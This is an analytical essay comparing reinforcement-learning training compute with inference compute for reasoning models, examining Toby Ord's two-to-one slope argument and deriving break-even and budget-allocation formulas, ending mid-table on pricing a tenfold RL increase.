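# Comparing RL training and inference compute: gains per tenfold increase and gains per dollar

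## RL training, inference and the claim that RL buys far less

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. Developers can improve such a model without making it bigger by giving it more RL training or letting it reason for longer on each question. Both take computing power (compute), and both have brought large gains. Going by the few curves that OpenAI has published, a tenfold increase in the compute for RL brings about half the improvement of a tenfold increase in the compute for answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this ratio that RL would soon become too expensive to drive much further progress. But the ratio doesn't account for what each tenfold increase costs, and multiplying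 a small budget by ten can cost less than raising a large one slightly.

### Where the compute goes

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining compute is the computation this takes. The resulting model writes fluently and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it tends to answer hard questions immediately, whether or not the answer is correct.

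RL comes afterwards. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as updating a model from rewards on its own sampled responses instead of having it imitate demonstrations. RL is simplest when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes a batch of attempts at one problem, often 16, and the program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm subtracts the batch's average from each score, then adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works roughly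 like this.

RL compute includes generating the model's attempts at each problem. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a model of 14 billion parameters, small by the standards of the leading companies, for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. That comes to about 1.6 million attempts, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

RL teaches the model a better way of working through a problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes a model that learned to notice its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example from o3, the successor to o1. On programming problems where it is hard to tell whether a solution is correct, o3 would often write a second, slow, brute-force program and compare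 the outputs of the two. OpenAI's engineers had hand-built test strategies of this general kind for an earlier system, but o3 learned to do this through RL.

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce each answer. The model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, so a chain ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much compute. A user can also use more inference compute by asking for many separate answers and choosing among them. OpenAI reported results for both approaches on the AIME, a 15-question exam for top US high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, which lacks the reasoning training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking o1's most common answer out of 64 attempts raised its score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

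The developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, however many people use it, but inference costs money on every use. In the comments under the forum copy of *How well does RL scale* (2025), Ord points out that inference costs grow with how long a model stays in service, how many users it has and how much each of them uses it, so a company can't recover these costs by finding more customers the way it can with training costs. Lifetime inference spending is the total cost of running a model from its release to its retirement. If every chain of thought becomes three times as long and nothing else changes, that total roughly triples.

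### Reading a logarithmic axis

The evidence about both kinds of compute comes in charts with the score on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds the same amount. On a logarithmic one each step multiplies by the same amount, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at equal distances. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude. If the points on such a chart lie on a straight line, then

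$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{compute}),$$

where $b$ is the slope: the number of benchmark points gained for each tenfold increase. The step from 1 unit of compute to 10 costs 9 units. The step from 100 to 1,000 costs 900 units, brings the same $b$ points, and takes up exactly the same width on the page.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, warns that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis means costs have to grow exponentially to keep progress steady. People are more used to logarithmic vertical axes, as in charts of the number of transistors on a chip, where a straight line means exponential growth. Ord's example is o3's result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The expensive version of o3 is a modest distance to the right of o1 on the chart, but that distance represents a more than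 1,000-fold increase in cost. This version cost about $3,000 to do a puzzle that an untrained person would do for $3.

These lines can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range, the points form an S-curve that is flat at both ends and close to straight between about 20% and 80%. Within the straight part, a method can improve in two ways. Its line can shift left, so that every score takes less compute by the same factor, or it can get steeper, which saves more compute at higher scores. Forethought's essay illustrates the second with alpha-beta pruning, a technique that chess programs use to skip moves that can't matter. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but the exponent halves, which doubles the slope.

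The slope measures the gain per tenfold increase in spending, but the cost of that increase depends on the starting budget. Suppose a school gains 10 exam points for each tenfold increase in spending on practice papers and 20 points for each tenfold increase in spending on tutors. It now spends $1,000 a year on papers and $1 million on tutors. To gain 10 points through papers, it must raise that budget to $10,000, an extra $9,000. To gain 10 points through tutors, it must multiply that budget by about 3.16, an extra $2.16 million. The same gain costs 240 times as much through tutors, even though their slope is twice as large.

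### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME with one attempt per problem. The left plot shows accuracy against the compute used for RL training, and the right plot shows it against the compute o1 used while answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed the numbers from them. Ord worked out from the charts that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. He later put the argument into an Oxford preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which reproduces another version of the chart with relative compute values on the axes. These values confirm the factor of 100.

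In the right-hand plot, 100 times more inference compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. In the left-hand plot, 100 times more RL compute raises the score from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord describes the RL slope as almost exactly half of the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Raising the score from 20% to 80% should therefore take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

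The same reasoning gives a general exchange rate, meaning the increase in RL compute that matches a given increase in inference compute. Write $r$ for the factor by which each kind of compute grows and $b$ for its slope. The two gains are equal when

$$b_{\text{RL}}\log_{10} r_{\text{RL}} = b_{\text{inf}}\log_{10} r_{\text{inf}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{RL}} = r_{\text{inf}}^{\,b_{\text{inf}}/b_{\text{RL}}}.$$

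With a ratio of two to one, the exponent is 2, so the RL factor is the square of the inference factor. Making the reasoning about three times as long (more precisely, 3.16 times) gives the same gain as a tenfold increase in RL, and making it ten times as long gives the same gain as a 100-fold increase.

Small errors in reading the chart cause large errors in the answer, because the ratio of the slopes is an exponent. The plot shows a gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a 60-point gain takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord gets 10,000 by rounding the slope down to 15. The difference doesn't affect his argument, but his figure is accurate to the nearest power of ten at best.

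Ord found the same inference pattern in Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on another edition of AIME, and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. He grants that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or climb more slowly. In OpenAI's own figures, for example, going from one attempt to 64 raised o1's score by 9 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in inference compute, a sixth of the slope in the chart. This isn't a fair test, because o1 started at 74%, already near the top of the S-curve. Still, the 30-point slope describes longer chains of thought in the middle of the range, and it may not apply to every way of adding inference compute.

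The best check for RL is a chart from the o3 launch video, which again shows AIME scores. It covers three orders of magnitude of RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. The score rises from about 26% to about 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, over a range a hundred times wider than in the original plot. But OpenAI (2025), introducing o3, described pushing a further order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". If the o3 points on the chart reflect longer chains of thought as well as more RL, some of the rise comes from inference, and the slope for RL alone is lower.

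The other checks compare whole models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, so by Ord's exchange rate o3 should match o1's score with about a third of the tokens, and it does in OpenAI's chart of score against tokens. Ord measured the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench (repairing faults in real software) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). I would put much less weight on the GPT-5 comparison if it stood alone, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and could only say that a further tenfold increase would fit.

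There is almost no data for other companies, because they keep their training curves confidential. Ord argues that their models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much more out of RL. He also accepts that RL had been good value up to then, because it started from so little compute. The training and inference plots are not wholly separate, because RL is part of what makes long chains of thought useful at all.

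### The millionfold estimate

Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain as large as the jump between successive GPT models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Each of those jumps used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which he takes to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would need six. Ord calls this "breathtakingly inefficient". For Grok 4, a model that xAI trained on 200,000 graphics processors, he pictures replacing each processor with five new data centres the size of the original and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

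The doubling comes from the o1 chart. The figure of 1,000 comes from two older sources, and neither of them studied reasoning models.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, and during a match they could use inference compute to search ahead through possible moves. Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training would replace about 225 times more inference, well short of 1,000. Self-play is a form of RL, so in Hex a tenfold increase in RL was worth slightly more than a tenfold increase in inference, the opposite of what Ord found for o1. Hex is very different from mathematics in English, but the result suggests that the two-to-one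 ratio is specific to particular systems and how people trained them.

Ord's other source is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, repeated the analysis with data that include reasoning models. The larger models needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord had earlier estimated that a tenfold increase in inference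 was equivalent to between half an order of magnitude and one order of magnitude of pretraining compute.

Each of these figures leads to a different answer once Ord's doubling is applied to it.

| Basis for the trade between training and inference | Inference worth 100 times more training | RL increase for one GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's figure | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Jones, Hex | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
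| Ruiloba Portilla, stated 1.4 orders | about 630 times | about 400,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | about 200 times | about 40,000 times |
| Ord's earlier range | 100 to 10,000 times | 10,000 to 100,000,000 times |

A million is the midpoint of the last row on a logarithmic scale, and it is a defensible central guess. The sources allow anything from 10,000 to 100 million, and even the low end of that range is large.

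### How firm the two-to-one ratio is

Ord at first linked the shallow slope to how little a model learns from RL per unit of compute. Every token of text carries information in pretraining, whereas a model in RL may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether its answer was right. A commenter on the forum copy of the post objected that this alone doesn't explain the slope, because making RL less efficient by a constant factor moves its line to the right without changing the slope. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

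Ord agreed, and in the exchange that followed he came up with a way in which it might. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average response grew steadily, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of a response grows in proportion to the number of training steps, then the total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, and 100 times more compute pays for only ten times more steps. Suppose the score rises by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in steps. Then

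$$b\,\log_{10}(\text{steps}) = b\,\log_{10}\sqrt{\text{compute}} = \tfrac{b}{2}\,\log_{10}(\text{compute}),$$

leaving constants aside, and the slope against compute is exactly half. Ord said he wasn't sure of this, and it rests on some sizeable assumptions. If it is right, developers could recover part of the slope by keeping responses short during training. The commenter expected RL to end up needing 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, where Ord's estimate implies three times as many. That would bring the millionfold increase down to somewhere between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold.

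Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) challenges the ratio itself most directly. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference often seems the more efficient choice. But it objects that the o1 axes have no numbers, that the slopes come from a handful of points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. The relative values in Ord's preprint answer the first objection for the slope, but not for cost, which requires absolute amounts. The other two objections stand. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the training cost, and that the slope has probably improved since.

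Evidence that slopes can improve comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare ways of doing RL. They fitted an S-curve to each, with a starting score $R_0$, a ceiling $A$ and a steepness $B$. Halfway up such a curve, the slope per tenfold increase in compute is about $0.58\,B\,(A-R_0)$, so either a higher ceiling or a steeper climb can raise it. Their recipe, ScaleRL, did well on both, and Epoch AI reads its slope as more than twice that of GRPO. The runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, and the scores come from held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

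If OpenAI and its competitors have doubled the gain from a tenfold increase in RL training compute since o3, and the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute hasn't changed, then the two gains are now equal and Ord's ratio no longer holds. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this has happened. On the other hand, longer reasoning may account for some of the apparent gain from RL in the o3 curve, which would make the gain from RL itself smaller.

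The only ratio supported by published frontier curves is still two to one in favor of inference. A reasonable working assumption is that, for scores between about 20% and 80%, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30. A doubling then adds 4.5 points for RL and 9 for inference. Cheng and colleagues derive straight-line and S-shaped laws for RL from a simple model of how training shifts a model's choice of strategy. They treat both laws as local approximations, and found that how well the fitted curves predicted later training varied with the training data and the kind of task. The slopes are therefore most reliable for modest increases in compute from a known starting point.

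## Converting a gain per tenfold increase into a gain per dollar

Turning the slopes of 15 and 30 points into prices takes two more numbers, the budgets that the increases start from. Let $R$ be the money a developer spends on RL for one model, and let $I$ be the model's lifetime inference spending. In the straight part of both curves, and if the two gains simply add up, the score is

$$S = c + a\log_{10} R + b\log_{10} I,$$

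where $a$ is the RL slope, $b$ is the inference slope and $c$ covers everything else, including pretraining.

### The gain from the next dollar

Differentiating the score gives the marginal gain from each kind of spending:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial R} = \frac{a}{R\ln 10}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial I} = \frac{b}{I\ln 10}.$$

The factor $\ln 10$, about 2.3, comes from using base-10 logarithms and cancels in any comparison. What remains is each slope divided by the budget already in place. The next dollar of RL brings more than the next dollar of inference whenever $a/R$ is larger than $b/I$, which means

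$$R < \frac{a}{b}\,I.$$

With slopes of 15 for RL and 30 for inference, a small amount of extra money brings a larger gain when spent on RL, as long as the RL budget is less than half of lifetime inference spending.

OpenAI's curves plot compute, while the formula uses money. The slopes are the same in both if the price of an operation stays constant, because the logarithm of the money spent is then the logarithm of the compute plus a constant, which becomes part of $c$. The threshold does depend on prices, because it compares the two budgets directly and an operation doesn't cost the same everywhere. To price a training run, Epoch AI divides the number of operations by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the run achieves, then multiplies the resulting hours by the hourly rent. It assumes 15–35% of peak speed for pretraining but only 5–20% for RL, because RL consists largely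 of generating text, which uses the chips less fully. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so a threshold measured in operations could be off by a factor of two or more.

Because $I$ covers the model's whole lifetime, it also grows with usage, but more usage doesn't change the score. The term $b\log_{10} I$ therefore describes the effect of lengthening the reasoning while usage stays the same. If twice as many people use the model, longer reasoning costs twice as much while a given amount of RL costs the same, so heavier use raises the threshold and favors RL.

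### The price of a whole tenfold step

Developers have bought RL in large steps, such as the tenfold increase from o1 to o3. A tenfold step costs an extra $9R$ and brings $a$ points. To bring the same $a$ points, inference has to grow by a factor of $10^{a/b}$, which is 3.16 for these slopes and costs an extra $2.16\,I$. The two prices are equal when

$$9R = 2.16\,I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \approx 0.24\,I.$$

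This assumes the developer can build on the RL it has already paid for. If it has to restart the RL from the beginning, the step costs $10R$ and the break-even point falls to about $0.22\,I$.

The break-even point for a whole step is about half the one for the next dollar, because returns diminish during the purchase itself. By the end of a tenfold RL increase, a dollar brings only a tenth of what the first dollar brought. Inference has to grow only 3.16 times to match it, so its last dollar still brings almost a third of what its first one did. The bigger the step, the more this counts against RL. For a gain of $g$ points, the break-even ratio is

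$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{10^{g/b}-1}{10^{g/a}-1},$$

and when $b$ is twice $a$ this simplifies to $1/(1+x)$, where $x$ is the factor by which inference would have to grow.

| Gain | RL grows by | Inference grows by | RL is cheaper if its budget is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | 0.50 of inference spending |
| 4.5 points | 2 times | 1.41 times | 0.41 |
| 15 points | 10 times | 3.16 times | 0.24 |
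| 30 points | 100 times | 10 times | 0.09 |

When the ratio of RL spending to inference spending is between 0.24 and 0.50, the next dollar gains more if spent on RL, but a tenfold increase in RL costs more than getting the same gain from inference. The developer should then spend more on both. Suppose it spends $200 million on RL and $500 million on inference and wants 15 more points. Getting them from RL alone would cost an extra $1.8 billion, and from inference alone an extra $1.08 billion. Raising RL to $500 million would add 6 points and raising inference to $1 billion would add 9, for an extra $800 million in total.

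### One inference bill and three RL budgets

The size of the RL budget can change whether RL training or inference gives the larger gain per dollar. This example uses a model with an illustrative $500 million in lifetime inference spending and three possible RL budgets.

| RL budget now | Price of a tenfold RL increase | Price of the same 15 points from inference | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | $1.08 billion | RL, by a factor of 120 |
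| $100 million | $900 million | $1.08 billion | RL, by a sixth |
| $1 billion | $9 billion | $1.08 billion | Inference, by a factor of 8 |

The RL slope is 15 points in every row, half the inference slope. Someone who looked only at the slopes would choose inference each time, but in the first row inference costs over a billion dollars for the same gain that RL provides for nine million. Ord attributed the good value of early RL to its small starting base, and the first row shows how large that effect can be.

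The costs in the middle row are close enough that uncertainty in the slopes could change which option is cheaper. If a tenfold RL increase brings 12 points instead of 15, inference can match it for about $760 million, which is less than the RL costs. If the RL slope has doubled to 30 since o3, which is plausible given the faster-climbing training methods cited by Epoch AI, matching the gain through inference would cost $4.5 billion, five times as much as the RL. Neither change alters which option is cheaper in the other two rows. For example, raising an RL budget of $1 billion tenfold costs another $9 billion, while inference could match the gain for $4.5 billion even with the doubled slope.

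### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer planning a new model can choose both amounts at once. Suppose it has a total budget $B$ for RL and inference together. If the last dollar of RL brings less than the last dollar of inference, moving a dollar across raises the score, and the reverse holds too. The best division is therefore the one at which the two marginal gains are equal:

$$\frac{a}{R}=\frac{b}{I}, \quad R+I=B \quad\Rightarrow\quad R=\frac{a}{a+b}\,B, \quad I=\frac{b}{a+b}\,B.$$

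The shares are proportional to the slopes. RL's slope is half of inference's, so RL gets a third of the budget and inference gets two thirds. The shares don't depend on the total budget $B$, so they are the same for a small developer and a large one. When the budget grows tenfold, both parts grow tenfold and the score rises by $a+b$, or 45 points, as long as the curves stay straight.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same rule without assuming logarithmic returns. It assumes that $\beta$ orders of magnitude of training compute can replace $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of inference compute without changing performance. The mix that uses the least total compute then puts a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ into training. In the essay's example, one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, and a company has split 300 units of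 compute evenly. It can raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, cut inference by 0.2, and get the same performance for about 283 units. Starting from the rule's split of 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same trade raises the total to about 315, and no other trade at this rate lowers it. On Ord's slopes, one order of magnitude of RL replaces half an order of magnitude of inference, which again gives RL a third of the compute.

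The proof depends only on the exchange rate at the developer's current position. Real curves bend, but at the best division the shares still match the slopes there. Epoch AI applied the rule to training as a whole, where the exchange rate is close to one to one, and concluded that AI companies should spend similar amounts on training and inference. The exchange rate would have to be ten to one to justify spending ten times as much on one as on the other, so a ratio of two to one is mild by comparison.

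Small departures from the best split lose few points. With slopes of 15 for RL and 30 for inference, a developer that gives RL a fifth or half of the budget loses about one point compared with the ideal third. Giving RL a tenth loses about 4 points, and giving it a hundredth loses almost 18. A developer that spends $1 million on RL and $500 million on inference is even further from the ideal. By the formula, it could gain 28 points for the same total spending by raising RL to $167 million and cutting inference to $334 million. While RL is this far below its ideal share, its budget should grow much faster than the inference budget.

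The same calculation works for more than two inputs. Rybin (2026) applied it to chess engines in *Compute Allocation for AI Discovery and Search*, using public data on how much each doubling of compute adds to an engine's Elo rating. Doubling the training compute adds about 26 points, doubling the search during a game adds about 110, and doubling the compute for exact endgame tables adds about 3. The resulting shares are 18% for training, 80% for search and 2% for endgame tables.

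Those shares are for one game, but engines are trained to play many. For $N$ games, Rybin changes the ratio to $18N:80:2$, where the last two numbers are the compute for each game. Multiplying those two by $N$ gives the totals for all the games, so the shares of lifetime spending are still 18, 80 and 2. The number of games therefore affects how long the engine should run in each game, but not how spending is divided between training and play. The same holds for a language model if $I$ covers its whole lifetime. When a model runs only a few times, as Rybin notes can happen in scientific discovery, each run can use an enormous amount of inference.

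### Ord's two rules

Ord has given two different answers on how to divide the money. In one, an October 2025 comment under the forum copy of his essay, he agreed that the best plan includes some of both RL and inference, and suggested that RL should grow by half as many orders of magnitude as inference. For example, a 100-fold increase in RL would go with a 10,000-fold increase in inference. RL would then become an ever smaller fraction of the total, and he put its contribution to the gains at 20%. He added that the recurring cost of inference complicates this calculation.

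He didn't show the calculation, but dividing the orders of magnitude in proportion to the slopes gives exactly this result. With logarithmic returns, the dollars should be divided in that proportion instead. Suppose a developer starts from the best division, with $100 million in RL and $200 million in inference. If it follows the October rule, it raises RL to $316 million and inference to $2 billion, and gains 37.5 points for a total of $2.32 billion. Growing both budgets by a factor of 6.8 brings the same gain for a total of $2.04 billion. The difference is modest at first, because small departures from the best division add little cost, but it grows with each further step. When both budgets grow by the same factor, RL contributes a third of the gains.

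Ord gave the other answer in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He wrote that, mathematically, it tends to be best to give each kind of compute a share in proportion to its gain per doubling, perhaps 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference. This is the rule derived above, since the gain per doubling is the slope multiplied by 0.30. He expected the pretraining share to decline as high-quality text runs out.

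The ratio also follows from Ord's millionfold estimate, in which the same gain takes two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, six of RL compute or three of inference compute. Ord's weakest estimate is his figure for trading pretraining against inference. Replacing it with Jones's result from Hex changes the ratio to roughly 2.4:1:2 and raises RL's share from 17% to 19%, which is very little difference.

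### Power laws with unequal exponents

With logarithmic returns, the best ratio of pretraining to RL doesn't drift without limit, however different the slopes are, though another commenter in the October exchange expected it to if the two scale differently. The best ratio of two inputs can drift that way under power laws, for example with an exponent of 0.2 for RL and 0.4 for inference, and the direction depends on how the inputs combine.

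| How the inputs combine | Best division | Inference growth to go with 1,000 times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error is a product, $R^{-0.2}\times I^{-0.4}$ | $I \propto R$ | 1,000 times |
| Error is a sum, $R^{-0.2}+I^{-0.4}$ | $I \propto R^{1.2/1.4}$ | About 370 times |
| Score is a sum, $R^{0.2}+I^{0.4}$ | $I \propto R^{0.8/0.6}$ | 10,000 times |

Each row comes from setting the marginal gains equal, as before. In the second row, the condition is $0.2\,R^{-1.2}=0.4\,I^{-1.4}$. Spending on inference quickly reduces its part of the error, so most of the remaining error is the part that only RL can reduce. RL therefore gets a growing share of the budget even though it has the weaker exponent. In the third row, the input with the larger exponent gets a growing share. Ord's October rule would be correct for a score like this with exponents such as 0.2 and 0.6. But OpenAI's curves are close to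 straight on a logarithmic axis, and a score with a maximum of 100% can't follow a rising power law for long.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) works out a case of drift in a linear model that can be solved exactly. The marginal gain from training falls with the square of training spending. The marginal gain from repeated attempts falls with a higher power of inference spending, $\beta+2$, where $\beta$ describes how quickly failures disappear as attempts accumulate. If $\beta$ is 1, the best split pairs 1,000 times more training with only 100 times more inference. Inference's share of spending therefore shrinks as the budget grows, as in the second row of the table.

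### A scaling law fitted on chess

Measurements of how the best division of compute changes are rare, because they require many complete training runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made them practical by using chess. They pretrained small language models to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, then fine-tuned them on puzzles with chains of thought made up entirely of chess moves, so that the models would consider several continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models by RL on further puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

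They ran this RL stage from 36 different starting points, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters with varying amounts of pretraining. Within each run, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. They combined the runs into one law:

$$S = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20\bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts human moves), $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the number of operations used for RL. The function $f$ gives the score after $10^{20}$ operations of RL, which rises as the loss falls. The function $g$ is the RL slope. In the fits that Shen and colleagues ran as checks, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to this slope, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4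 to 1.4 points.

With a small budget, almost all the compute should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little with a weak starting model. The best RL share rises as the total budget grows. Among the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. In the fitted law, where the developer can also choose the model size, the best share is about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model does.

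The rule that shares follow local slopes explains the increase. For a model of a given size, the pretraining loss approaches a floor, so each further tenfold increase in text eventually lowers it by less. The RL slope, meanwhile, gets steeper as the text increases. Both changes shift the best division toward RL, which Ord's two rules don't account for because they assume constant slopes.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Near its maximum, the predicted score hardly changes with the division of compute between pretraining and RL, so a wide range of RL shares does almost equally well, although the whole range shifts upward as compute grows. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 points. Leaving out every run of the largest model raised the error to 4.8 points, so predictions for even larger models may be less accurate.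 The researchers measure compute in operations rather than dollars, counting 10 operations per parameter for each RL token and 6 for each pretraining token. If an RL operation costs more than a pretraining operation, the cheapest mix contains fewer RL operations.

The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on how success is measured. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. They also ran RL on mathematics from 14 pretraining checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model, and again found that more pretraining led to a higher score after RL and a steeper RL slope. That supports the form of the law outside chess, but they didn't test the best split there, and they warn against using the chess figures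 to make predictions about language models. The law also has no term for inference, so it doesn't show how to divide compute between RL and longer reasoning.

The best RL share does not have to rise with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on labeled examples) and RL in a mathematical model made of single-layer networks. Pretraining gets the largest share in this model, as in most of the chess results, but the best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls. One reason is that more fine-tuning beforehand raises the level RL can eventually reach, so a developer with a large budget has grounds to spend more on fine-tuning. The networks are far simpler than any language model, and the calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining the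 labels. For real systems I would trust the chess experiments more, at least within the range of budgets they cover.

### Where the formula fails

The conversion formula is least reliable at very small RL budgets. As the budget approaches zero, $a/R$ grows without limit, so the formula predicts an enormous gain from the first dollar, but real RL often starts with a plateau. In the model that Patel and colleagues analyzed, a learner earns a reward only if it gets a whole series of decisions right. With six decisions and a 60% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds 5% of the time, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. At 90%, it succeeds 53% of the time. The gain per dollar therefore rises before it falls. The team saw the same kind of plateau when they trained a small language model by RL on school mathematics problems without fine-tuning it first. In the $500 million example, the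 estimate of 15 points for $9 million is valid only if the straight part of the curve extends down to an RL budget of $1 million.

At the other end, the curve flattens as it approaches its ceiling. For the S-curve that Shen and colleagues use, the slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the distance from starting level to ceiling that the score has climbed. At $p = 0.9$, the slope is only 36% of its maximum. If the RL curve has reached that point while the inference curve is still at its steepest, the threshold for the next dollar falls from 50% of inference spending to 18%.

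The ceiling can be well below 100%. For the smallest chess models, the fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of the puzzles, depending mostly on the quality of pretraining, and more RL can't take a model past its ceiling. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a related kind of saturation in about 120,000 processor-hours of RL on language models. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments they tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem, and 512 remained best even at the largest budgets. They argue that this is expected when the starting model and the set of problems are fixed. A developer who wants to stay on the straight line may have to buy new problems or a better pretrained model, and the price of the RL step should include them.

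The value of $a$ also depends on how the developer divides the RL budget. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) kept that budget roughly constant and varied the shares used for generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. With simple scoring rules, the runs that earned the most reward used about 72% of the compute for updates. With a second model grading each step of the reasoning, the figure was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. The practical effect looks small so far. The best runs under the five scoring systems got between 69.8% and 71.4% on a 500-question test, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

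The most serious error is adding the two gains as if they were independent. In the scaling law of *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ operations, and drawing $k$ samples from it takes $2Nk$. Because $N$ appears in both terms, a larger model needs more compute for every later answer. Once the calculation includes inference, the best plan is to train a smaller model on much more text. RL also tends to increase the compute per answer, by making chains of thought longer. With an inference bill of $500 million, an RL run that doubles the length of the average answer adds $500 million to the price of the step.

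## Finding the size of the RL budget and pricing the next tenfold increase

The conversion starts from the RL budget in dollars, which developers almost never publish. They do sometimes publish the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. This ratio shows how much a bigger RL run would add to the total training cost and, combined with an estimate of the pretraining cost, gives the RL budget.

Let $P$ be the cost of pretraining and $r$ the cost of RL as a fraction of it, so that $R = rP$. Training then costs $P(1+r)$ altogether. If the developer keeps the same pretrained model and makes the RL $k$ times as large, training costs $P(1+kr)$, so the total rises by a factor of

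$$\frac{1+kr}{1+r}.$$

For a tenfold increase, with an illustrative $100 million of pretraining and the working slope of 15 points, the formula gives these figures.

| RL as a fraction of pretraining | Total training cost rises by | Extra cost | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 times | $9 million | $0.6 million |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times | $90 million | $6 million |
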